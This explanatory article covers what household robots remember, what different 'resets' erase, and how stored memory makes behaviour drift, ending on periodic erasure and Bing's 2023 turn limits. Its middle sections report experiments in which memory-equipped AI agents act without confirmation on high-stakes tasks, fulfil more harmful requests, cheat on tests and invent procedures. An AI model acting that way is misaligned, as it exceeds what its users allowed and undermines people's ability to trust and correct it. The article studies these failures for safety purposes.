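# Memory retention and reset policies for household robots

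## What a household robot remembers and what a reset erases

A household robot does physical work in a home, such as vacuuming, folding laundry, fetching things or watching for falls. Most of these robots store information about the home. A robot vacuum keeps a floor plan. A humanoid, meaning a robot with arms and roughly human proportions, may also record where the scissors are, who takes sugar in their tea and what happened last Tuesday. These records affect what the robot does later. Owners want this because they would otherwise have to tell the robot every evening where the plates go. But after some months in a home, a robot may also do things its manufacturer never tested.

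Many household robots have a button or menu for erasing their memory, but people use the word "reset" for at least half a dozen operations, from closing a conversation to restoring the robot's original software. Each operation clears some of the robot's memory stores and leaves others intact. When a household robot should forget therefore depends on what information it holds and where that information is stored.

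### Home robots in late 2026

The typical household robot is a vacuum, and robot vacuums have been in homes for more than twenty years. Robots that adapt to their owners have also existed for years. *Beyond Tasks* (Menik and Jayalath, 2026) cites Sony's robot dog AIBO, whose learning mechanisms changed its behaviour over time. Household robots with hands are newer, and very few people have one yet.

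The best known is NEO, a humanoid from 1X. In its launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X priced the robot at $20,000 or $499 a month and promised first deliveries in 2026. In April, 1X (2026) announced that its Californian factory had started full-scale production, that the first year's capacity of more than 10,000 robots had sold out in five days, and that it still planned to ship the first robots to customers that year. Weave Robotics began shipping Isaac, a robot that only folds laundry, to early adopters around San Francisco at about the start of 2026, for $7,999 plus $450 a month, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*.

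Other companies are still testing. 周 (2026) reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that the American start-up Sunday put its robot Memo into 20 homes in the autumn, and that over several weeks it handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding jobs, without a human operator for 99.8% of its working time. Adcock (2026), who runs the robot maker Figure, posted in September that the company had rented 30 homes to test its humanoid. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus to customers in late 2027, according to Lambert's (2026) *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. LG has not given a price or sale date for the walking version of its CLOiD, according to Business Today's *LG CLOiD bipedal home robot to debut at CES 2027*.

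There is little public information about what these machines remember. In their launch statement, Jang and colleagues say that NEO recalls context from past conversations and adapts its responses, and they mention grocery lists, birthdays and progress in language lessons. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, NEO can also remember where its owner left the keys. The launch statement gives no figure for how long NEO retains any of this.

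Sunday and Figure advertise that their robots work in homes they have never seen, with no new training. If one trained model serves every home, anything specific to one home has to be stored outside the model, in files such as maps and notes, which are much easier to delete than a change to the model. But neither company's result rules out later training on what the robot records in the home, so household learning may not always stay in files.

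### An example household

In a hypothetical household, two adults live with a child who has a nut allergy and a grandmother who has poor balance. They have had a humanoid robot for 90 days, and it has built a map of the house and a record of where the family keeps things. One of the parents told it about the allergy in the first week. It has found a faster route from the kitchen to the laundry, past the stairs. It has also learned, though nobody meant to teach it this, not to alert anyone when the grandmother stumbles and says she is fine.

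Around day 60, the grandmother stumbled twice in a week. Both times she caught hold of the counter and said she was fine. The robot sent an alert each time, and one of the parents dismissed both as needless. Software that looks for patterns in the family's reactions turned the two dismissals into a general rule not to send an alert when she says she is fine. Although each dismissal was sensible, the rule is dangerous because someone who has just hit her head may also say she is fine.

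### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

Robotics has borrowed three terms from the psychology of human memory. Episodic memory is a record of particular events that the robot took part in or saw, with time and place. Semantic memory consists of facts about the home and its people, stored separately from the events in which the robot learned them. Procedural memory consists of learned ways of doing things, which a robot may store as written routines or as changes to its model. *LMEB* (2026), a test of how well software retrieves stored text, divides memory in much the same way, though it uses documents and dialogues and involves no robots.

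In the example household, the afternoon when a parent explained the allergy is an episode. "The child is allergic to nuts" is a semantic fact, and it remains true and useful after the robot has lost all record of that afternoon. Checking the label before packing a snack is a procedure.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, treats spatial memory as separate from episodic memory and skills. Spatial memory is lasting information about objects and their locations. Under the three-way division, a map counts as semantic memory because it holds facts about the home but no record of the trips the robot made to gather them.

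One experience can leave traces of all three kinds. The robot may retain the grandmother's stumbles as two log entries, a note that she dislikes fuss, and the rule about alerts. Deleting the log entries would leave the note and the rule in place.

### Where each store sits and how it reaches an action

A robot stores most of its memory about a home in external memory, which consists of notes, maps, logs and databases outside the trained model. The model consists of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A note has no effect until the software looks it up. Typically, when a request comes in, the software searches for a few relevant records and adds them to the model's input with the current camera image. The model then chooses a skill such as "pick up" or "go to the kitchen", and a controller turns that into movement. Gao and colleagues stress that new information can change the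 next action in this way without altering any weights.

A robot builds its floor map by driving around and using its cameras or laser sensors to work out the shape of the rooms and its own position in them. The map is usually a file stored on the robot, and a person may add names to it, such as "laundry". The route planner reads the map directly, without needing a language model. The robot would also store the family's faster route past the stairs there, as a path or as a preference for one corridor over another.

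The robot's map records where it has seen objects. DynaMem, one of the systems in the survey by Gao and colleagues, divides space into small cubes and stores for each a description of what the camera saw there, the source image, a time and a count of observations. When someone asks for a cup, the software finds the cube that best matches the request, and the robot drives there. If the depth camera later detects empty space where the cup was, the software deletes the old entry, but only if that spot is within about two metres of the robot. If someone moves an object while the robot is elsewhere, the map keeps the old location until the robot looks there again. In changing surroundings, DynaMem picked up and delivered the object in 70% of trials, compared with 30% for a system whose map never changed.

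*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that saves camera frames as memory. In a kitchen it had not seen before, the robot used these frames to find medicine that was out of view when a person asked for it. It needed no training on that kitchen.

Facts about the residents are mostly stored as short pieces of text. Somebody states them, or a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) extracts them from conversation. They may be kept on the robot or on a server that runs the assistant. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026), for instance, describes a system that keeps them in files a person can open and edit. A record of a nut allergy affects what the robot does only if a search of its memory retrieves it at the right moment. A request to "make the kids a snack" has to trigger that retrieval even though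 nobody mentions nuts.

An event log records what happened, in order. ReMEmbR, another system that Gao and colleagues describe, uses a model to caption the robot's video at intervals and stores each caption with the robot's position and the time. To answer a question, a language model searches the captions by wording, place or time, repeatedly if necessary. The time per question stayed roughly the same as the recordings got longer. However, the answers depend on how accurate the captions are. When asked for a soda machine, the robot drove to a water fountain because a caption had described the fountain as a "silver machine".

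Logs grow, so many systems have a language model condense them. The robot memory system MEM keeps compressed video of the most recent moments of a task and a running text summary of the rest, which allows tasks of up to fifteen minutes. Over weeks, a similar process can reduce a hundred entries to a sentence. Inference is most easily mistaken for observation in summaries. Gao and colleagues give the example of a record that reads "cup held" after the robot issued a grasp command, although nothing confirmed that the fingers closed on the cup. In the example household, a summary might read "grandmother recovers well from stumbles and prefers no alerts", although no one said that. The sentence can remain in memory after the two log entries it was based on are gone.

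Unlike stored descriptions, learned routines specify what the robot should do. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), a model receives video of a person's day at a desk, filmed from behind by two cameras, and must build a list of rules that each pair a trigger with an action. The aim is for a robot to bring the milk when the person takes out cereal, or clear away a bowl when they have finished. On the first day, the model has no earlier memory or human feedback to check the rules against. The household's bad rule has the same form, since its trigger is a stumble and a few words and its action is to stay silent.

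A routine's influence on a plan depends on when the planner consults it. *MEMORA* (2026), a planning system for a particular person's kitchen, directs its planner to fetch a stored routine first, then preferences that might affect the plan. The planner uses object records to link the plan to real objects and a general search as a fallback. This order is reasonable for making breakfast, but a mistaken routine would shape the plan before the planner retrieved any individual event that contradicted it.

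Weights, unlike files, have no entries to look up. Training adjusts a very large number of values a little at a time, and the result affects every decision the model makes, even in situations unlike those it was trained on. The training may happen on the robot or, more commonly, on the manufacturer's computers, which send back new weights as an update. Gao and colleagues insist that new weights be validated before release, and that release alone not put them into use on a given robot. Some designs combine files and weights. LOTUS, a system that learns skills from demonstrations, adds each new skill to a library and also trains a controller to choose among the skills, so deleting one from the library would leave the controller's training unchanged.

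A household robot's raw recordings consist of video, sound, and logs of its joints and motors. They rarely guide its actions directly, but software can use them to regenerate nearly everything else the robot remembers, including a caption or a rule that somebody has deleted. Recordings also let people see inside the home. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes how a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes control of NEO and sees through its cameras when it can't do a job alone.

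Finally, cloud copies are data that has left the house, such as backups, conversation histories and recordings kept for training. A robot can produce them even if it does most of its computing on board. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that each remote session with an expert helps improve the model that all NEO robots share. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* notes that 1X lets owners opt out of contributing. A family's data can therefore slightly change the model weights sent to its own robot and to those in thousands of other homes.

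### What people mean by "reset"

LG gives owners of its robot vacuums a function for resetting "learned data". The owner holds down two buttons for three seconds, waits for a chime, checks that all the lamps are lit, presses Start/Stop and switches the machine off and on again. The reset deletes the Home Diary data, what the vacuum has learned about cleaning, its data on smart devices, the cleaning schedule, the user's settings and the language setting. On models with a network connection, it also deletes the registration.

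The reset on LG's vacuum erases more than its name suggests. It deletes the schedule and language the owner chose along with the cleaning data the vacuum learned, and the procedure offers no way to keep one and erase the other. The instructions cover only the vacuum itself and don't mention copies on LG's servers. This matters little for a vacuum, since the owner can set the schedule again in a few minutes. It would matter more for a robot that stores someone's allergy and a fall-alert rule.

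Six operations go by the name of reset, or get confused with it.

Ending a session clears the working context, which is the text and images in the model's input during one conversation or task. Anything the software has already written to a file stays.

Expiry automatically deletes a record when it reaches a set age. A periodic reset instead wipes a whole store on a fixed date, including entries from the day before.

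Selective deletion removes chosen records and leaves the rest. A person or program first has to find those records and any summaries and routines that the software derived from them.

Rollback returns the robot to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. This erases everything the robot has stored since then, both good and bad. What rollback can undo depends on what the manufacturer included in the checkpoint. For example, restoring a saved copy of the notes can't undo a change to the weights.

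A factory reset restores the software state and settings the robot was delivered with. It is the least selective of the six, and an owner can use it without knowing what went wrong or when.

Unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a model that has already trained on it. Retraining the model from scratch without the data is sure to work, but it takes a great deal of computation for a large model, so researchers have been looking for approximations that take less. Unlearning changes only the model's weights, so a robot whose model has unlearned a family's recordings may still have the recordings in storage.

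A rollback or factory reset can be periodic, running on a schedule, or triggered, running after a test or monitor finds a problem. The timing does not affect which stores each operation reaches. The table shows these stores for a typical robot. "Household records" covers the map, object sightings, facts, event logs, summaries and written routines.

| Operation | Working context | Household records | Changed weights | Raw recordings on the robot | Cloud copies |
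| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ending a session | Cleared | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Expiry | Stays | Old ones go | Stay | Old ones go | Go only if the server applies the same limit |
| Selective deletion | Stays until the session ends | Chosen ones go | Stay | Chosen ones go | Go only if the request reaches the server |
| Rollback | Cleared | Return to the checkpoint | Return only if the checkpoint includes them | Depends on the checkpoint | Stay |
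| Factory reset | Cleared | All go | Return to the delivered version, if the robot holds a copy | All go | Stay unless the owner also deletes the account data |
| Unlearning | Stays | Stay | Chosen influence goes, more or less completely | Stay | Stored files stay; a shared model changes only if the manufacturer treats it too |

Suppose the parents in the example household discover the rule about stumbles on day 90. Ending the session doesn't remove it. If event logs expire after 30 days, the entries for the two stumbles have just been deleted or soon will be, leaving the rule without the evidence that explains its origin. Selective deletion can remove the rule and keep the record of the allergy, provided the rule is stored as a line of text that somebody can find. If the summary saying that the grandmother prefers no alerts remains, the software may well write the rule again.

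A rollback to day 59 removes both the rule and the summary. It keeps the record of the child's nut allergy, which dates from the first week, but erases whatever the robot has learned in the past month, such as the new place for the medicines. Unlearning would be the right tool only if the rule had entered the robot's weights, for example through training on recordings of those two afternoons. A factory reset clears the rule from the robot's files in a few minutes, but it also erases the allergy record, which the robot needs when it packs the child's lunch.

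## How accumulated memory changes behaviour

In the example household, the robot stopped reporting the grandmother's stumbles, although nobody had reprogrammed it and no part had failed. This is drift, a gradual or sudden change from the behaviour the manufacturer tested at release, caused by something the robot has stored or learned.

A tester can check for drift by running the robot through the same situation twice, once with the memory it has accumulated and once with the memory it had on delivery. If the robot sends an alert after a stumble with its delivery memory but not with its accumulated memory, the accumulated memory is responsible. Most of the experiments below make some version of this comparison.

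### Telling drift from other changes

Ordinary errors don't depend on memory. A robot that drops a wet glass on day 90 could have dropped it on day 1. But an error can turn into drift if the robot stores it. If a robot mishears "more salt" as "no salt" and records that as a preference, it will leave the salt out of later dinners too.

Wanted adaptation is harder to distinguish from drift because the same software produces both. A robot that learns which cupboard holds the plates is doing what its manufacturer designed it to do, with one new fact added. The family's approval is a poor guide, since the parents were probably glad when the alerts stopped. A better test is whether the robot applies a lesson only in situations where the experience behind it justifies doing so.

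*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) formally defines when a memory is too broad. The scope of an interaction history H, written sc(H), is the set of situations in which the lesson from it is warranted. The scope of a stored memory m, written sc(m), is the set of situations its wording covers. The memory is too broad if sc(m) includes any situation outside sc(H). Even an accurately worded memory can mislead, because the system may act on it in situations that the wording doesn't cover.

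Suppose that acting without asking is fine in the context where the robot learned to do it, c₀, and harmful everywhere else. A note reading "act without asking, in c₀" does no harm if the robot follows it exactly. If the note loses the words "in c₀", the robot acts without asking everywhere, and its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a new situation x is not c₀. In the household example, the two dismissals justified silence when the grandmother had caught hold of the counter, but the rule covered every stumble after which she says she is fine.

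Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers. They argue that information can be legitimate when the system stores it but become unsafe once later processing makes it last longer, carry more authority or apply more widely.

Drift can arise from a family's own well-meant remarks, unlike an attack in which an outsider deliberately plants false records in a robot's memory.

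### Semantic, procedural and goal drift

Drift can affect what a robot takes to be true, how it does things, or what it is trying to achieve. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic drift" for the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising. Suppose the parent who explained the allergy said that the child reacts even to traces of nuts. After several summaries, the record might read "don't give the child nuts". The robot would then leave out the walnuts but might pack a biscuit whose label warns of traces.

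Procedural drift, in the same paper, is the reinforcement of poor ways of doing a task. The household's alert rule is an example. The robot may still have an accurate record of both stumbles and the grandmother's poor balance but respond wrongly to the next stumble.

In goal drift, the robot's priorities change. Suppose a parent who is late for work asks the robot, once, to be quick with the laundry. If the robot stores this as "the family prioritises speed", it may later carry a full basket along the faster route past the stairs while the grandmother is coming down them. Liang and colleagues tested the same kind of request on a coding assistant. Users told it to prioritise speed on one task, and it wrote a note for later sessions. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the priority to that task. Depending on the model, 77% to 99% of the notes stated a standing goal.

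### How one reaction becomes a habit

The process begins with feedback. When a parent dismisses an alert about a stumble, the software has to infer why. The alert may have come at a bad time or been badly worded, someone else may already have been in the room, or the parent may not want alerts about stumbles at all.

The software then stores its guess, usually as a line of text that tends to leave out the circumstances. The hand on the counter explains why the parent wasn't worried, but a short rule about stumbles would probably not mention it.

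Days or weeks later, the grandmother stumbles again, and a search retrieves the rule because the words match. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes this step as y = π([x; M(x)]), where the model π receives the new task x together with the retrieved memories M(x) and produces the output y.

Repetition strengthens the rule. Each time the robot stays silent and nobody complains, the software may count another success. Chen and colleagues warn that success on one task is evidence that an update was useful there, but does not justify using it more broadly. For the alert rule, even the evidence of usefulness is weak. A robot that sends no alerts gets no reactions that could correct the rule, so the first clear sign of a mistake might be a serious fall.

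Errors in old rules can also affect new ones without the software rereading the old rules. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how stored errors shape what a system does, and how the next update then draws on the record of those actions. An engineer who hides the old rules while the software writes new ones prevents direct copying, but errors can still reach the new rules through that record.

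### The misevolution experiments

The best-known evidence that accumulated memory changes behaviour comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" for cases in which a system's own learning leads to unintended and sometimes harmful results. They studied software agents without bodies, meaning language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

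In one experiment, a coding agent built on the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and stored strategies distilled from its own attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its input. No one had told the agent to be less careful, but it refused 54.4% of the requests with the strategies, compared with 99.4% without them. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled, called the attack success rate, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded.

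In a second experiment, on feedback, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each consisted of a history of past actions, their ratings, and a new request for which the highly rated habit was wrong. In the medical example, earlier patients had rated reassurance highly, and the agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the harmful habit in more than 60% of cases. Without memory, none of the seven models tested responded unsafely.

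That zero means the models could recognise the right response and the history led them away from it. But the researchers wrote the histories by hand to contain a misleading pattern, so the 60% measures how readily a model follows such a pattern once it is in memory. We can infer little from it about how often ordinary use would create one.

In a longer test, closer to ordinary use, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. Researchers tested its safety on ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Ten requests per test give only a coarse measurement, and this was one scenario with a model that is now old. Still, the agent's stable behaviour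 over the first 50 rounds did not predict how much one incident would change it.

Changes to weights, by contrast, reduced safety gradually. Shao and colleagues let two small models train themselves for 200 steps on programming tasks the models had invented, and tested them every ten steps. In a separate test, an agent that had trained itself to operate a computer lost its earlier habit of avoiding phishing sites. So a household robot that learns through stored notes might change abruptly after one evening, while one that retrains its model might get slightly worse every week.

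The researchers also tried remedies, each of which helped but did not restore the original level of safety. To counter the effect of memory, they added an instruction that the stored experiences were for reference only and that the agent must decide for itself. The coding agent's refusal rate then rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the feedback cases, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. To counter the effect of changes to the weights, they gave one model a round of extra safety training, which raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

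### Newer models and milder instructions

Many of those models date from 2024 and 2025, but a November 2026 study by Liang and colleagues suggests that most of their successors still have the problem. The study used Claude models up to Fable 5, together with GPT-5.6, and its set-up is close to the household's dismissed alerts.

In one experiment, an agent did a trivial coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. In a new session, with the note in its input, it faced a simulated task with far higher stakes, such as a large payment, where checking the details would reveal a reason to stop and ask. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of runs. With a note, Sonnet acted unsafely in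 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%.

All the notes came from coding tasks, yet they did about as much damage in everyday tasks as in coding. They also led agents to skip safety checks that they could have run without bothering anyone, even though the user had never asked them to skip these checks.

Much of the problem arose when the agents wrote their notes. Of the 599 notes the researchers rated, 93% were broader than the instruction behind them. When an agent received the raw transcript of the chore instead of its own note, unsafe actions were usually less common, but their rate was still between 10% and 60%. Transcripts contain all the original circumstances, so in those runs the agent overextended the lesson when it acted. The researchers also couldn't reliably predict from a note's wording how much harm it would do, which makes reviewing a robot's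 notes a less promising way to keep it safe.

These tests have limits too. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, and they put the note into every later session automatically. A household robot would first have to retrieve the note, and often it wouldn't.

More capable models were not reliably less affected by accumulated memory. After ten sessions of legitimately updating outdated software tests, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of tasks in a benchmark designed to tempt it to cheat, up from 29%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18% to 19%. But when Fable 5's notes came from users who had suffered from overly lenient feedback, it reported non-existent flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% for any model without memory.

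Written skills can spread harm in the same way. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for turning past tasks into reusable skills. The researchers cleared every session but kept the skill library. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm when given an innocent request in a new session. The agents had first completed an unsafe task, so the study is better evidence of how unsafe behaviour persists than of how it arises in households that make only safe requests.

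### What rewriting does to a memory

In the example so far, the note was too broad when the agent first wrote it. Notes can also get worse later, because many systems have a language model revise them repeatedly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this process, which they call consolidation, in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*.

In the cleanest test, GPT-5.4 started with 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without any memory. It then built a memory of lessons from those puzzles while it could see the correct solutions. When it wrote the memory in a single pass over all the puzzles, it still solved every one. When it revised the memory after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 54% within ten rounds. The solutions were correct and the puzzles were the same, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline. Across ten repetitions on a wider set of 33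 puzzles, average accuracy also fell, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5%.

Zhang and colleagues found that the lessons went wrong in three ways. The model sometimes merged experiences that didn't belong together. It also left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. As a result, in a text simulation of household chores, lessons about moving an object interfered with a task that required cleaning the object first. Finally, when its recent experience covered a narrow range of cases, the model wrote lessons that fitted those cases but failed on slight variations.

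The researchers then restricted what each update could do, to find out which step caused the damage. With ordinary rewriting, accuracy after 400 steps was 43.2%. It rose to 50.0% when the model could only add notes, and to 70.0% when it also couldn't see its earlier notes while writing new ones. Keeping the raw records and writing no lessons gave 76.6%. So editing old notes does harm, old notes distort new ones, and the model loses some information the first time it summarises the records.

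Strong models did not escape this when they had full control over their own memory. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them a free hand to inspect, revise and delete notes over 400 steps, with these results:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
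| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved before they declined. Sonnet 5 still finished better than it would have without memory, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished worse. A robot with this kind of memory could impress its owners for the first month and then gradually become less useful.

Rewriting doesn't always create errors. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which a model kept a running total of purchases and compressed its memory after each one. It produced no errors unless a wrong subtotal was planted at the first step, in which case the mistake spread to later totals. This differs from Zhang and colleagues' results probably because a running total leaves little to interpretation, whereas their task required models to work out what each experience meant and how far it applied. If so, a robot's count of the clean towels should survive repeated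 summarising better than its account of how the grandmother copes with stumbles.

A false record in memory is hard to notice. *MemDoctor* (2026) tracked errors that researchers had inserted into the memory of an agent that handles text and images. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distorted records were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. When the researchers asked the model to look for the fault, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases. The test covered only 20 scenes and one mid-sized model. Such errors are probably hard to notice because an answer that agrees with the record looks well supported, and there may be nothing else in memory to contradict it.

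Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, observed semantic drift in simulated homes. One resident stayed home ill for ten days, which changed where objects were likely to be. A drinking glass, for example, was more likely to be by the bed than in the kitchen. The robot saw only where things and people were, and every night a language model revised the robot's written summaries. A week after the resident recovered, 426 notes still placed objects in the rooms they had moved to during the illness. None mentioned the illness, and most listed the object as being there at a certain time of day or "always".

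A glass on a nightstand is too little evidence to diagnose an illness, so the researchers told the model the cause in a further test. It then correctly predicted where the resident's things would go, but in seven of eight runs a later nightly update deleted the cause from the notes. A robot could lose the reason for an allergy precaution or a fall alert in the same way and keep only the behaviour.

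### Evidence from simulated and physical robots

Nearly all of this evidence concerns software that writes code, answers customers or solves puzzles. It applies to robots to the extent that a robot's planner works the same way, with a language model reading stored text before it chooses an action, as it does in many household designs. But a robot also has cameras, motors and separate safety controls, which could catch a bad plan or introduce new failures.

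Zhao and colleagues ran the closest test, using a simulated household where a language model plans physical actions. They first had the planner build up experience on 269 harmless chores, then gave it 269 hazardous instructions and counted how many it carried out. All seven models they tested became less safe.

They also checked whether a longer input alone would confuse the models, by replacing the memories with extra general instructions of about the same length. The table covers the version where memory grew as the planner worked. It gives the percentage of hazardous instructions each model carried out without memory, then the change in percentage points under each condition.

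| Model | Carried out without memory | Change with memories of harmless chores | Change with extra instructions instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | +8.9 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.5% | +7.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | +6.7 | +2.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | +6.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | +2.6 | −2.6 |

The content of the memories caused the drop in safety. Zhao and colleagues argue that because records of finished chores are records of acting, they push the planner to act when it should refuse. Retrieving more memories at once reduced safety further, even though each memory was harmless. Safety fell early in the runs, and no model returned to its starting level.

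These figures overstate how much caution the memories removed. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in 39% of the cases that turned from safe to unsafe, the memory had mainly helped the model write its plan in the correct format. Before that, a formatting failure had blocked the task. The result for the people in the house is the same either way. The increases in the table, between 3 and 9 percentage points, are also much smaller than those of Shao and colleagues.

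Memory can also improve safety. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a simulated household agent that stored lessons about hazards and how to deal with them. Its share of tasks completed safely rose from 17.8% without memory to 42.2% after 60 practice episodes. At first the lessons made it mistime some actions, such as turning off a tap before the cup was full, but its timing improved with practice. Zhao and colleagues' planner had stored only how to get chores done, so what a robot records seems to matter more than whether it records anything. However, when Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusals to an agent that worked on websites, it became safer but also began to refuse harmless requests.

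Research on robots whose weights change after deployment has mostly examined whether learning a new skill destroys old ones. These studies use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that such models largely keep their old skills. In tests on physical robots, however, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found that the simplest way of training on one task after another caused severe forgetting, although a more careful method let a robot learn ten different tasks in sequence.

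*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), however, reports on models that still performed their trained tasks after further learning but had lost some of their ability to cope when conditions differed from training. A manufacturer that retested only the original tasks would miss this loss, but the owner would probably notice it in a home, where the light changes and someone leaves a bag in the hallway.

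None of these three papers measured safety around people. No study appears to test a physical household robot's safety both when it is new and after months of learning in a home. One reason is that few robots learn in this way yet. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoids that improve themselves after deployment, notes that manufacturers usually train a robot's models beforehand and then freeze them. The survey found no benchmark designed for humanoids that continue to learn, and no humanoid system that explicitly prevents an update from weakening a safety-critical skill.

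Nguyen and colleagues also point out a kind of drift that the software experiments could not have revealed. A robot stores a description of its own body, including the length of its arms and the behaviour of its joints, and uses it to predict what a movement will do. This description slowly becomes wrong as joints wear and sensors shift. A robot with a loose wrist might then simulate a new way of carrying hot soup, find it safe, and spill the soup on someone.

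## The argument for periodic erasure

If accumulated memory can make a robot less safe, an obvious precaution is to erase it on a fixed date, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The manufacturer tested the robot only in its released state.
2. Stored experience moves the robot away from that state.
3. Nobody can rely on monitoring to catch the change in time.
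4. Erasing the memory returns the robot to the tested state.
5. The harm this avoids is greater than the value of what the robot loses.

If all five hold, someone should erase the robot's memory at regular intervals.

The argument is reconstructed here from partial versions that people have put forward for chatbots, software agents and ordinary computers. The misevolution experiments support the claim that stored experience changes behaviour, although they mostly tested software agents. Erasure restores the tested state only if it reaches every store that affects the robot's actions. Whether the harm avoided outweighs the loss varies from home to home, because a robot that only folds laundry has much less to forget than one that watches over a frail grandmother. The claims about testing and monitoring need a longer assessment.

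### Earlier proposals

Engineers have long restarted servers on a schedule because programs that run for months tend to fail. Some shared computers also restore a saved configuration every time they start. In *Intentional Amnesia*, Anderson (2026) applies the same idea to drift in AI agents. Anderson runs four agents that sort bug reports, review code and do similar work for a software project, and wipes each agent's working context every 15 to 120 minutes. The agent starts each cycle with no record of its earlier work, reads a policy file and the project's current list of issues, and then does its job.

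Anderson adopted this design after agents with hours of accumulated context began to skip work and invent procedures. Eight hours in, one agent wrongly concluded that a critical bug was already on the project's list. With regular wipes, an agent handles the same issue the same way on Monday and on Friday, and anyone investigating a bad decision only has to check the policy file and the input. This is one practitioner's account, without a comparison group. The wipes are also much milder than a factory reset, because everything worth keeping is stored in outside records that the agents reread each time.

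Most writers on robot memory have not focused on periodic erasure for safety. *We all need to forget, even robots*, a 2017 essay from Western Sydney University, argues that robots should discard irrelevant information and gives legal and privacy reasons for forgetting, but it does not propose scheduled erasure for safety. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks* warns of dangers such as deception; without them, drift would be the only reason to limit memory.

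### Bing's conversation limits

Microsoft tried frequent resets on a far larger scale in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. According to GeekWire, a conversation with the chatbot left New York Times columnist Kevin Roose too unsettled to sleep. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or depart from its intended tone. Microsoft suspected that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Reporters also got defensive replies after only a handful of questions, so session length was probably not the only cause.

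On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context. The company said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft later described its safety measures in *The new Bing* (2023), where it called the problem "conversational drift" and gave the limit on turns as its remedy.

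Many users asked for longer chats. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* post of 21 February announced a first increase in the chat limits, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reports two later increases.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
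| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By June, Microsoft allowed sessions twice as long as the length at which it had first reported trouble. It was also improving the model during those months, so it seems to have treated short sessions as a stopgap. Copilot, its successor to Bing's chatbot, can remember facts when users ask it to and delete them on request. Microsoft (2026) lists no limit on turns among Copilot's current safeguards.

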